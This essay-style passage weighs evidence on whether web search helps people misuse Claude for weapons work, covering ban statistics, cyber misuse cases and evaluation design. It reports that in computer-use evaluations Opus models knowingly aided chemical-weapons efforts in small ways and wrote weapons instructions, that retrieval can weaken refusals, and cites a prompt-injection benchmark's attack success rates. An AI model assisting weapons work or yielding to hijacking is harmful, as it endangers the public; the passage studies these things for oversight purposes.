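Anthropic's cyber cases show more clearly how agents can exploit public information. A suspected Russian espionage operator used AI to compile lists of phishing targets from public sources. Anyone could find the individual facts, but automation made it easier to collect and use them at scale. Biosecurity specialists worry about public information being assembled in this way, although a list of email targets is much easier to use than laboratory instructions.

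Some reports about Claude and weapons describe tests rather than use by customers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Anthropic found this in evaluations of computer use, probably the same ones in which Opus 4.6 wrote weapons instructions in a spreadsheet.

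Outsiders also have little way to check the real cases. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the press repeats Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is fair with respect to verification. Publishing the conversations could spread dangerous information, but Anthropic could let independent biosecurity experts review them and publish their conclusions. It could also state which tools each user had switched on without revealing anything hazardous.

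### What account bans can and cannot show

The numbers in Anthropic's Transparency Hub are much larger than those in the case studies. The first row below comes from the Hub's February 2025 edition and the second from its August 2025 edition. The last row comes from the January 2026 edition, as reported in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
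|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Account bans more than doubled after Anthropic gave all users web search in May 2025, but the increase is not evidence that search caused more misuse. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in late 2024, before Claude could search the web. The number of bans also depends on how many people sign up, how many create fake accounts and how hard Anthropic looks for them.

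The Hub does not break these bans down by type of harm or by tool, so a person who used Claude from an unsupported country and a person who asked for help with a pathogen could each count as one ban. The appeals are also a poor measure of the bans' accuracy. Anthropic overturned only about 3% to 4% of appealed bans, but most banned users never appealed, and someone with several disposable accounts has little reason to.

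An account also doesn't reliably identify the person using it. In one of the 2026 cyber cases, an attacker used a stolen API key, the credential that gives software access to an AI model, for about three weeks. Banning the account behind a stolen key would stop the attacker's access, but the account would belong to the victim of the theft.

Anthropic can produce more informative figures. It studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarised the behaviour it observed on each one. In a similar review of biology bans, it could count how many users had search or Research on, how often Claude answered and how often the guards intervened. Those totals would be safe to publish unless there were so few cases that the totals identified someone.

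### What government evaluators have contributed

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could help with verification, since they are independent of the companies and Anthropic has worked with both. They analysed chemical risks for Opus 4, but Anthropic published no scores from that work, so it does not help outsiders estimate the effect of search.

Their more visible contribution to Anthropic's recent results was helping Gray Swan create a prompt-injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, and Haiku 5.5 did far better. Like other hijacking tests, the benchmark does not measure retrieval of hazardous information.

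Evaluators may also need to test more than web access. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological software across a whole project, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. An agent could search for such a tool and then run it, so a test that grades only written answers would miss part of the effect. A government laboratory with secure facilities is better placed than a university group to test search and biological software together on sensitive tasks.

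### Weighing experiments against records of use

The experiments and the misuse records have almost opposite weaknesses. Experimenters know how many harmful requests they sent and can change one condition at a time. But they choose the requests, and most are not about weapons. They also count a complete-looking answer as a failure even if a novice could do nothing with it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how wide the gap between a complete-looking answer and practical help can be.

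Misuse records involve real people with real purposes, but nobody knows how many cases are missing. If Anthropic found 80 people seeking dangerous information, the record would look the same whether there had been 100 such people or 1,000. The record could also include innocent people, since Anthropic acts on suspicion when it cannot determine a biologist's purpose.

Hazardous retrieval may be especially easy to miss because a conversation reviewing published papers may look like ordinary study, whereas a hacker who uses Claude to break into a company leaves commands, stolen data and victims. The Research feature can also replace dozens of revealing questions with a single request. The small number of known biological cases is therefore weak evidence that few people have tried.

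The experiments are better evidence of what web access adds, because only they include a comparison. They give fairly good evidence that retrieval can weaken refusals in small open models, but much weaker evidence of a large effect on Claude. The records are better evidence of whether people try to misuse Claude for biology, though they don't show how often this happens.

Anthropic could combine the strengths of both by taking real requests that its staff had judged dangerous, running them in a secure environment with web search on and off, and having biosecurity experts grade the answers without knowing which were produced with search on. The requests would come from actual misuse, and the difference in grades would measure what the web had added.
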